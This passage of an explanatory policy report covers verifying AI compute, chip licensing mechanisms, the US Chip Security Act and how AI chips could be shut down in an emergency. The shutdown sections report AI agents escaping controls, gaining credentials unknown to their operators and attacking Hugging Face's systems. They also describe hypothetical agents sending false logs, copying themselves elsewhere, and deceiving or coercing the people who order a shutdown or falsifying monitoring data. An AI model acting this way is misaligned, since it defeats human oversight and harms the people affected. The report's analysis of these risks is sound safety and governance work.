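That comparison understates how well inspection works, because the hidden work used 8-bit whole numbers, which are poorly suited to training a frontier model. With re-running and several favourable assumptions, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the most that could be hidden to 5.9% of capacity. One assumption is that inspectors know the chip's clock speed, but no method for checking it is ready to use. That 5.9% would still allow about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations a month, three-quarters of what the operator declared. Bookkeeping is therefore better at exposing large gaps than at ruling out small ones.

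### Six layers and how ready they are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews to sort the evidence into six layers. It considers rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. If fully developed, each layer could check compliance largely by itself, so a failure in one would not defeat the whole system.

| Layer | What it provides | Readiness |
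|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what a chip ran | Needs research; present chips may be too easy to hack |
| Network taps | Samples of data sent between chips | Needs research; the best versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power and similar readings, combined with re-running | Needs research, sealed servers and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon |
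| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use for other purposes |

The three layers that depend on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. A large project is hard to keep secret because so many people know about it. OpenAI's published list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 names, and Google's for Gemini has 1,254. A government could still limit a forbidden project to a small, closely watched team, and that becomes easier as AI does more of the engineering.

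Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, are more optimistic. They see no technical obstacle to monitoring or restricting chips at the level of the data centre, including by using off-switches and classifying work from outside measurements. This is easier to accept for off-switches than for classification, because the 2026 classification experiments used simulations or at most eight chips, and disguising the work still defeated some of the detectors.

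### Can operators keep their secrets?

Companies fear that inspectors could steal model weights, training methods or customers' data. Governments may also fear that a foreign sensor is a tool for spying or sabotage.

The simplest way to protect confidential information is to collect less data. Power readings taken once a second contain no code or text. Faster probes can expose more. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of models and even users' text. Their detector worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, so inspectors could use a slower probe that probably reveals less. In Shavit's proposal, the developer would first give inspectors only a hash of each snapshot and transcript. A hash is a short code that identifies a file without revealing its contents.

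Secrets are harder to protect during re-running, because a computer has to read the real data and weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and secure the computers, while the operator would control every outside connection and check people as they left. Only a small result, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the cluster. For sensors, both sides would approve one simple design and take random samples apart to look for hidden parts.

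These replies are reasonable, but they depend on facilities that don't yet exist. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Companies might accept it sooner from their own government, which can already punish leaks, than from a rival state.

### Large operators and small owners

A large operator is easier to monitor in almost every way. It has engineers who can explain the records, staff who might report a violation and one network to observe. Its power use also gives a clearer signal, because many chips pausing together cause a regular fluctuation in the site's power draw. On a single A100, that fluctuation was only about 0.4% of the power draw.

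A small owner may have 100 chips in a shared building, no dedicated meter and one part-time technician. Fixed costs are also spread over fewer chips. If a secure meter and its upkeep cost $20,000 a year, that is $2 per chip at a site with 10,000 chips and $200 per chip at a site with 100. Covering 10,000 chips at 100 small sites would take 100 meters and, for Kimpson's method, at least 100 sets of recordings.

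Programs that classify what chips are doing may also need more adjustment for small owners, who often have a mix of hardware. Rahman and Tajdari found that a program trained on one type of data-centre chip was usually more than 90% accurate on another, but programs trained on gaming cards often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

Inspectors could leave many small sites alone if the rule covers only large training runs. A site with 100 H100s running at 40% of full speed would need more than eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Exempting such a site is safe only while it works independently of other sites, and inspectors would have to monitor its outside connection to confirm this.

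## Can every chip be made to carry the same safety mechanism?

Monitoring 100 small sites from outside costs far more than monitoring one large site, so a safeguard on every chip would help. Such a safeguard, called a hardware-enabled mechanism, is a function in a chip, its firmware or its housing that reports on or limits how the chip is used. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary parts. But a single mechanism is unlikely to work on every chip, because many older chips, consumer cards and Chinese chips would lack it, and an owner with a laboratory may be able to disable it.

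### Starting with the right firmware

A safeguard in firmware is useless if the owner can load firmware without it. Secure boot prevents this. When the chip powers up, a security circuit checks that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, and the chip doesn't start if the signature is wrong. An owner might still try an old version with a genuine signature, so the chip also has rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that can only go up.

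*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) notes that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 has both protections. They don't help if the manufacturer signs a flawed firmware version, because any chip that still accepts that version can run it indefinitely. Nvidia made a similar mistake in 2021, when it accidentally released a driver that removed its own limit on how fast the RTX 3060 gaming card could mine cryptocurrency.

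### Licences that run out

Petrie's design uses these protections for an offline licence, a small file that lets a chip run for a set number of clock cycles. The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number, the cycle allowance and a regulator's signature.

1. At start-up, the chip looks for a licence with its own identity number, a valid signature and a higher licence number than any it has used before.
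2. If there is none, the chip asks for one and does no other work.
3. If there is one, the chip records the licence number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. The chip counts down as it works. At zero, it stops and looks for the next licence.

In Petrie's example, a licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At about 1.7 billion cycles a second, that lasts a little under a week.

The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can email a list of chip identity numbers to the regulator and load the licences by hand. This is an advantage over location checks, which don't work on a chip kept offline. A smuggled chip would stop working unless somebody applied for a licence for it, and if inspectors found a chip missing, the regulator could stop renewing its licence.

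The chip needs a record that nobody can erase, so that an owner can't use the same licence twice. Petrie suggests one-time fuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore. He thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses, and the number on the H100 is not public. If each licence burns one fuse, 100 fuses would allow a new licence every 18 days over five years. Switching the chip off also cancels the rest of the current licence, so frequent restarts would use up the fuses sooner. Longer licences would save fuses but would also let a stolen chip run for longer.

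Owners could also try to save up licences, so Petrie would have the regulator ask for signed proof that a chip had used its old ones before issuing more. Someone might tamper with the wires that carry the cycle count. The chip could make tampering harder, but not impossible, by comparing several clocks and cancelling the licence if they disagreed.

The worst failure would be theft of the regulator's signing key, because the thief could then license any chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two out of three. One stolen key would then not be enough to license a chip, and no single government could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

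Petrie estimated that engineers would need three months to build a basic version and six months for a more robust one. He thought chips could have it within a year, and that a version with stronger hardware protection would take two to four years. These estimates are rough because he didn't have access to the chips' internal designs.

### Limiting links or adding a guard

Scher and Thiergart describe another mechanism, called a fixed set, which is a block of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow outside connection. If the outside connection carries one gigabit per second and the chips generate a million words a second for users, at five bytes a word, the text uses only 4% of the connection. But sending the 200 gigabytes of gradients from a 100-billion-weight model would take about 27 minutes for each exchange.

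Nvidia has sold chips with slower links, such as the A800, but those chips have slow links to all other chips. A fixed set of chips keeps fast links within the group, so the group can still run large models. But the limit doesn't restrict training within the group, and a group of the same size becomes more powerful as chips improve. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 128 of Nvidia's B300s match nearly 500 H100s.

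*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the most ambitious design, which would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure alongside a second, smaller processor, called a guarantee processor. All data going to or from the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt the data, sign records of the chip's work and, optionally, enforce rules. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), such rules could limit the number of operations or the size of a training dataset, or require a licence.

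Governments could change the rules by updating the guarantee processor's firmware, without replacing the chips. But owners would have to accept a device that can read everything their chips send and receive. To address this, the designers propose making the processor open-source and encrypting its output so that only the intended recipient can read it. Outsiders could look for hidden functions in the open-source design, but somebody would still have to check that the processor in each enclosure matched it.

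The table shows how far each mechanism has come.

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Secure boot and rollback protection | On the H100 |
| Cryptographic attestation | On Nvidia's recent data-centre chips |
| Ping-based location verification | Demonstrated on the H100 |
| Slower links to all other chips | Sold in the A800 and H800 |
| Offline licence | Design, published in 2024 |
| Fast links only to a fixed set of chips | Proposal |
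| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Still a concept in 2025 |

### Why one standard would leave gaps

Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei all design their own chips, with different firmware, security circuits and signing keys. They could agree on a licence format much more easily than on a common circuit. Petrie's licence file would work with either firmware or special hardware, so each company could build its own meter that accepts the same file. With a guarantee processor, the companies could also share hardware, because every manufacturer could put the same extra part next to its own chip.

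Chips already sold are a bigger problem because their owners have to install new firmware, while a manufacturer can load it onto new chips in the factory. Petrie suggests that governments require the update where they can. Elsewhere, governments could make future purchases easier to approve for owners who install it, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. A cloud company that buys chips every year would probably comply, but somebody with a smuggled chip has no warranty or approval to lose, and the chip will keep running on its old firmware.

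The share of older chips would fall as new ones are made. If the world's AI chip capacity keeps tripling each year and every chip made from 2028 onwards carries the mechanism, chips without it will make up a third of capacity at the end of 2028 and a ninth a year later. But those chips would still be running, with three times the capacity of all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026.

It may be possible to add protection to hardware already in use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers retrofits as well as new chips, and changes to firmware or software alone. One option is to reuse the network interface controller, the part that connects a server to the network. A retrofit means opening every server, which is realistic for a cooperative operator with thousands of identical machines but much less so for hundreds of small owners.

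Many consumer and workstation cards have no attestation function, so they could not prove they were running the approved firmware. A law could require manufacturers to add one to new cards, but that would put gamers' computers under a licensing system to control a small number of buyers. Exempting these cards would be simpler, but a company could then avoid the mechanism by building a cluster from them.

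The United States alone could not enforce a standard on Huawei's chips. The Chinese government could order Huawei to add the same safety mechanism, but it has little reason to do so unless it helps write the rules and holds one of the signing keys.

### Why a guarded building helps

Petrie acknowledges that his firmware design is vulnerable to physical attacks, but he expects these attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. How much protection that gives depends on where the chips are.

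Suppose a technician can disable a chip's licence meter with one day of laboratory work. In a guarded data centre with 10,000 chips, disabling the meters on 500 of them would mean taking at least 63 eight-chip servers out past the cameras, doing 500 days of work and returning the servers with their seals unbroken. If the work leaves visible marks, inspectors who examine 59 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Inspectors can even compensate for chips that have no mechanism by installing a meter on the building's power supply and a limit on its outside connection.

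The owner of a private cluster with 100 chips needs only 100 days of work to disable the built-in meters, with nobody watching. The technician can practise on spare chips and break a few. Private clusters have no other safeguards, such as seals, cameras or outside meters, to reveal the tampering. Built-in mechanisms would therefore be most useful there, but that is also where owners can most easily break them.

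### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some kind of mechanism on exported AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

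The committee's version would not create a single standard. Exporters could satisfy it in about four ways, and the Commerce Department would decide which ones to require. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a June draft for the annual defence bill, lists them:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all of its chips are accounted for
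- ping-based location verification
- any other method that Commerce thinks can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

(The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but they are not the cryptographic kind.)

The Commerce Department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Amazon might only have to vouch for its chips in Johor, while a Malaysian competitor might have to accept audits or location checks. This flexibility helps sites with no internet connection, but it also means a chip could comply without containing any new safeguard.

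The committee gave Commerce more time than the original bill did. The table uses Rehman's comparison of the two versions.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | After 180 days | After 1 year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | After 180 days | After 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | After 1 year | After 2 years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

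If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the basic requirement would start by December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030. Rehman considers this timeline far too slow, though the Commerce Department could act sooner.

Under the committee's version, companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism could not rule out that a chip had gone to a prohibited country. They would also have to report signs of tampering, but would get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first. Huizenga's June draft weakened this duty by saying the rule "may" include it. Without the duty, a company could learn that 1,000 chips had stopped responding and not tell BIS. Both versions would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory because it would also help verify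 a future treaty.

The bill also has several exemptions. The June draft exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so the 3 million workstation cards that Chinese companies ordered in 2026 would need no mechanism. It also exempts chips in the United States, where 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone. Even with perfect compliance, the law would therefore cover little more than a quarter of that capacity. It would cover a chip already abroad only if someone re-exported the chip or transferred it within the same country.

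Commerce could also waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American companies and conflicted with national security. It would first have to show Congress that existing export powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips that lacked such mechanisms. If Huawei's exports grew quickly, Nvidia's chips might therefore lose their mechanisms.

### What the bill does about kill switches

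A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The June draft says it may not be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also says Commerce need not require physical changes to chips for location checks.

This clause separates mechanisms that report from those that restrict. A location check only reports, so Commerce could require it. An offline licence makes a chip stop, and a fixed set limits its connections, so the bill does not instruct Commerce to require either.

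The Chip Security Act would not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch, or Congress from requiring one in another law. Its clause on kill switches only limits how officials may interpret the bill. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by a campaign group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, therefore overstates the clause when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

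### Where the bill stands

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

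The defense bill text released on December 8 would require businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. They quote a former White House official who says the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. The House had not yet voted when the article was written, so none of this was law.

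### Who wants tracking, and who fears it

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says the United States needs confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The sponsors also make a commercial argument. The original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Bill Huizenga, 2025) suggests that better detection of smuggling could let more countries receive larger shipments with less paperwork. Companies that develop tracking tools, such as Lucid Computing, would gain customers from the law, which is a good reason to let outsiders test their products.

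The Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups objected in July 2025 that the tracking requirements were burdensome and might not work. They asked for a full review of feasibility and standards first, Transformer reports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes trade associations as saying that the technology must be validated "at a global deployment scale", and replies that this is impossible before deployment. Both sides have a point. Commerce could start with a few countries where smuggling is common, which the June draft would allow.

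Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Nvidia accepts software that the customer controls and does not consider it a backdoor. It worries about tracking mainly because foreign customers who distrust its chips may buy from competitors.

Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately called tracking feasible but never put it in writing. His account weakens the industry's technical objection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", so the private remark may not differ much from the company's public view. Neither statement addresses the commercial objection.

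Security experts have long opposed built-in government access. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, which encrypted messages but let law enforcement read them. Experts warned that criminals could exploit the same access, and the government dropped the plan. A location check is much less intrusive because it reveals no data and cannot stop the chip. The warning applies better to offline licences, because an attacker could do serious damage by stealing the signing key or blocking the licensing office. Petrie recommends that researchers with no ties to the manufacturers try to break any licensing system before anyone relies on it.

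The tracking bill seems to have added to the concerns that led Chinese authorities to question Nvidia about backdoors in 2025, Transformer suggests. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip measures into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

The bill's kill-switch clause is unlikely to reassure Beijing. Nvidia could deliver a location check through a firmware update, and could deliver Petrie's offline licence the same way. A Chinese buyer has to consider what a future Congress might require, and Foster has already said what he would like it to require. But Nvidia can sign new firmware for its chips whether or not the bill passes, so a buyer who fears a hostile update already has a reason to prefer Huawei.

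## Can AI chips be shut down in an emergency?

An operator can probably switch off the AI chips in a known data centre within an hour, even if the chips contain no kill switch. A government would find this much harder if the operator refused. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Switching off the chips doesn't delete the model, and another copy may be running elsewhere.

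### Five ways to stop the chips

The table lists five methods, from narrowest to widest. The times are rough estimates, measured from when the order reaches someone willing to carry it out.

| Method | Who can do it | Time needed | What else stops | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a job or suspend an account | Developer or cloud provider | Seconds to minutes | Other work on the account | Little beyond the company's own records |
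| Cut a cluster's network | Cloud provider or data-centre operator | Minutes | All online services on the cluster | Whether the machines respond, but not whether they are computing |
| Power off racks | Data-centre operator | Minutes remotely, hours by hand | Everything in those racks | Cameras, a visit or separate power meters |
| Cut a building's whole supply | Data-centre operator | Minutes to hours | Everything in the building | Power draw, heat and whether generators are running |
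| Stop renewing chip licences | Regulator | Up to the length of a licence | All work on those chips | A gradual fall in power use |

Ending a job is the most precise method and the easiest to undo. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The company overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. But ending one job doesn't stop an agent that can use another account, and Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already acquired accounts and credentials unknown to their operators.

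Disconnecting a cluster from the internet stops an agent from attacking outside systems or copying itself to them. But the chips keep running, so a training run inside the building can continue. If the operator refuses to disconnect the cluster, the government has to get internet carriers and exchanges to cut it off instead. A single missed connection could leave the cluster online, and Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers to order such a cutoff unsuitable, untested or both.

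Powering off the AI racks stops the computing and leaves the rest of the building running. Scher and Thiergart suggest confirming that the racks are off with cameras or an inspection. AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment, so chips stacked on a table are clearly not running. To check that a whole building is shut down, inspectors could rely on its power draw and perhaps thermal imaging, as long as they also knew about any generators on site.

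Power readings are less useful for confirming a shutdown if the building also houses ordinary servers. Suppose a site has 10 MW of AI chips and 10 MW of other computing. If the operator secretly leaves 5% of the AI chips on, they draw only 0.5 MW, which an inspector could easily mistake for heavier use of the other servers. A separate meter on the AI racks would solve this.

Inspectors also need to know that the chips stay off. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would require owners to power off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't adequately verify. Inspectors or approved devices would then continually check that the chips were not running.

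### Why cutting the grid connection is not enough

Colgan and colleagues rank disconnection from the grid last among six responses to an out-of-control AI, because it is the most costly and least precise. It may not stop the chips, because engineers design data centres to survive power cuts. Batteries take over instantly and last long enough for diesel generators to start. In some designs, a spinning flywheel supplies power until a diesel engine is running.

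NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* shows how this works on a large scale. NERC oversees the reliability of the North American grid. On July 10, 2024, a part failed on a high-voltage line in an area with many data centres. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Nearby data centres switched to backup power, which removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid.

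No utility had disconnected the data centres. Many of them had a control that counts voltage dips and typically moves the site to backup power after three dips in a minute. The site then stays on backup power until staff reconnect it by hand, so about 1,260 MW remained off the grid for hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 1,500 MW could supply roughly a million H100s, although NERC does not say how much of this load was AI.

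A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, says about 3,800 MW of data-centre load switched to on-site generation after another line failed. The first sites to leave the grid raised the voltage, which prompted others to leave.

If a utility disconnects a data centre, the site's generators may start and keep the chips running. Operators commonly store at least a day's diesel and can order more. A site with its own gas turbines may not need the grid at all.

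To stop the chips, staff could disable the generators and any other on-site power plant, then cut the grid connection. Ordinary backup batteries would then run out, usually within minutes. Staff could also open the breakers between the backup system and the racks. Either way, the authority needs someone on site or remote access to the building's electrical controls.

A sudden shutdown also affects other electricity users. When demand suddenly drops, the grid's voltage and frequency rise, and operators have to reduce generation. PJM needed nine minutes in 2026 to bring supply and demand back within its limits. Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of computing equipment, so stopping it would be comparable to the 2024 event, which caused no serious grid problems. Stopping several such campuses in one region at once could exceed anything PJM has experienced. If there is time, the authority should warn the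 grid operator and shut the campuses down one at a time.

### What existing grid powers can do

American authorities already issue emergency orders to data centres to prevent blackouts. In July 2026 the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use backup generators during a heatwave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An October order let an electricity distributor direct large customers to backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Both measures free up electricity for other users but let the chips keep running.

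Texas has gone further with a 2025 law, *S.B. No. 6*, that requires utilities to be able to cut power to certain new customers when a shortage forces them to disconnect some users. The requirement covers customers who connect at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities.

The mandatory rule has no minimum megawatt threshold. Utility Dive gives a minimum of 75 MW, but the law uses that figure for its connection standards and for a voluntary scheme that pays sites to reduce demand. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a law firm's summary, also describes the mandatory rule as covering all new non-critical customers at transmission voltage.

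That voltage requirement still excludes small sites in practice. A 1 MW site with 1,000 H100s would normally connect to the local distribution network, so the rule would not cover it. At one kilowatt per chip, even the 75 MW figure corresponds to 75,000 H100s.

The connection standards also let the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, order large sites with substantial backup generation to either use it or reduce their demand. A site that uses its backup generators can continue computing.

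In one of the first major tests of the law, Texas regulators considered a data centre that shares a site with a power generator. Their order of July 23, 2026, requires the data centre to be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes, using a physical breaker if necessary, according to Utility Dive. White & Case reports that the grid operator, ERCOT, must give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". The order suggests that a large site can stop quickly if its owner installs the right equipment in advance. But the law provides these powers for electricity shortages and does not extend them to dangerous AI models.

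### How long a licence takes to run out

If chips needed regular licences to keep working, a regulator could stop them without entering the building. Suppose each licence lasts 30 days and renewal dates are spread evenly over the month. If the regulator stopped renewing licences, each chip would run until its current licence expired, which would take 15 days on average and 30 at most. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, about 333 would stop each day, and more than three-quarters would still be running after a week.

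Waiting for longer licences to expire would be far too slow in an emergency. If licences lasted only an hour, every chip would stop within an hour of the last renewal, but 10,000 chips would need 240,000 licences a day. A fault at the licensing office would also soon stop the chips of every law-abiding user. In Petrie's design, each licence might burn one fuse. If so, a chip with 100 spare fuses would use them all in about four days of hourly licences.

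Longer licences are more useful after the emergency than during it. When they expired, even chips that nobody could find would stop working, provided the chips had the mechanism and their owners had neither disabled it nor saved up licences.

### One campus or a hundred small sites

To shut down ten thousand chips on one campus, authorities need one order, one operator and one set of checks. If the same chips are spread across 100 small sites in ten countries, authorities need 100 orders valid under ten legal systems, someone at each site who can reach the breakers, and proof from each site that the chips are off.

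Even a small failure rate then matters. Suppose each site independently has a 95% chance of shutting down within an hour. The chance that all 100 sites shut down in that time is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. On average, five sites, with 500 chips in total, would still be running after an hour. For a 95% chance of stopping them all, each site would have to be about 99.95% reliable.

Losing 95% of the chips, leaving 500, would badly slow a large training run, though some training methods can continue after a site drops out. But a single site with 100 H100s could still keep a copy of a finished model running.

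A shutdown is much easier if the sites have the same owner. If one cloud company owns all 100 sites, its engineers may be able to switch them off from one control room, and its home government can pressure it to do so. If the sites have 100 unrelated owners, some won't respond, and only the host governments can send people into the sites.

### Copies of the model elsewhere

Copying the 200 gigabytes of a 100-billion-weight model to another site takes less than three minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. An AI agent that could copy itself might therefore finish doing so long before the 30-minute Texas deadline, so the operator should usually cut the network before the power.

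Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than the authorities can find it and issue an order. They think the case for cutting power is strongest when a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware.

In one example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model into an agent for cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, extracts payments and sends the firm false logs. The model's original developer controls neither the agent nor the chips, so it can't stop the attack. The data-centre operator can stop it, but might be unwilling to act without a court order.

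Barnett and colleagues also consider shutdown relatively straightforward while a model is confined to data centres. They are unsure whether anyone could stop a model that has spread to personal computers. They suggest tracing copies through internet addresses. They also suggest stricter identity checks by cloud and financial services to prevent an AI from renting more chips. Their last-resort options include shutting down parts of the electricity grid and disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulse weapons.

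In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines similar options, including a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and a global internet shutdown. Either would seriously harm people who depend on electronics and the internet. Protecting the model's weights so that copies never leave the data centre would do much less harm.

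### Who can order a shutdown?

Companies can already switch off their own chips, and cloud contracts commonly let providers suspend customers who break the rules. If a company refuses to shut down its chips, Colgan and colleagues think the US government's most realistic option is to go to court, which takes time. They think officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at risk. The law is therefore most likely to delay a shutdown in a serious but limited emergency, like the one in their example.

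Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to do it. Alex Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, a proposed amendment to a British cyber security bill, addresses both. It would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running there. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk.

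Those regulations would have to require data centres to install shutdown equipment, maintain secure communication channels and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If the minister used further enforcement powers, such as closing the premises, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

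The shutdown power might not cover a dangerous model that its developer uses only internally, because the amendment defines an AI system as "used or deployed" only if it is available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by June 3, 2026. The bill later reached the House of Lords, where peers proposed further changes, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

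US Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, co-introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would require companies to build shutdown mechanisms into their AI systems. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Lieu's office, also describes proposals for reporting AI incidents to a government department within seven days. For the most serious incidents, the department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress. These reports could help prevent further incidents, but they would come too late to stop the one being reported.

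### Hospitals, false alarms and misuse

A data centre may rent space to a hospital and an AI company in the same building. If the operator cuts power to the whole building, the hospital could lose access to patient records. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend keeping AI chips away from other important computing. Shutting down the AI chips could still disrupt critical services, because some may depend on AI. Operators can limit the damage by keeping an up-to-date list of which customers use which racks, and hospitals can keep a working backup at another site.

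False alarms would be a problem even if they were rare. If 1,000 clusters each had one false alarm every 1,000 days, an automatic system would needlessly shut down one cluster a day. Developers regularly save progress during large training runs, so an interrupted run would lose only the work since the last save, but a service with millions of users would stop immediately. It therefore makes more sense to automate narrow steps, such as suspending an account, than to let software cut the power to a building.

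Requiring human approval creates a different weakness. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI system could deceive, persuade or coerce the people who would order a shutdown. It could also falsify the monitoring data or take over the computers that would carry out the order. A breaker that staff can operate by hand would still work if those computers failed.

The shutdown system could also become a target. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that the switch would lead to disaster. This worry is reasonable for a remote switch that controls many data centres, because a hacker could shut them all down and a government could use the switch against its critics. Manual breakers in each building are much harder to misuse on a large scale, but slower in an emergency. As with Petrie's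 licences, requiring approval from several separate organisations would reduce the risk.

### What a longer halt would need

An emergency shutdown might last hours or days. Barnett and colleagues also examine what governments would need to halt dangerous AI work for much longer. They grade 35 measures by technical readiness, where "high" means there are no technological obstacles and "low" means there is no working prototype. The table shows some of the grades most relevant to controlling chips.

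| Measure | Technical readiness |
|---|---|
| Track chip shipments | High |
| Inspect data centres periodically | High |
| Monitor or restrict chips at the data centre, including with off-switches | High |
| Bring chips together in declared data centres | Medium |
| Protect model weights from theft | Medium |
| Monitor or restrict chips through built-in mechanisms | Low |
| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low |

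The grades cover technology but not legal authority, so a "high" grade for off-switches doesn't mean a government could order anyone to use them. Barnett and colleagues compare five plans for a halt, all of which need substantial control over chips through tracking, monitoring or limits on manufacturing. Most of the plans also rely on some measures with low readiness.

One of the plans avoids much of this difficulty by stopping the production of new AI chips. Rival governments could easily check whether the few advanced factories had stopped, and Barnett and colleagues think this might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips. But the plan depends on the world not yet having enough chips to build such systems. Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025, and the world's stock of AI computing capacity may triple in 2026 alone.

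## What changes when training is spread over many sites?

Spreading a training run over many sites can make its chips harder to find, inspect and switch off, but how much harder depends mostly on the size of each site. Huge campuses remain easy to find even when a company links several of them, but a developer that links hundreds of small clusters could escape rules that apply only to large ones. Training over the ordinary internet is still far behind the frontier. Covenant-72B, the largest such run as of March 2026, used about a thousandth of the computing that went into Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025.

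### Why chips exchange results, and how they can do it less often

In ordinary training, groups of chips pool their gradients after every step so that their copies of the model stay the same. This may happen several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Over slow connections, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way, over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second, would take about 5,000 years.

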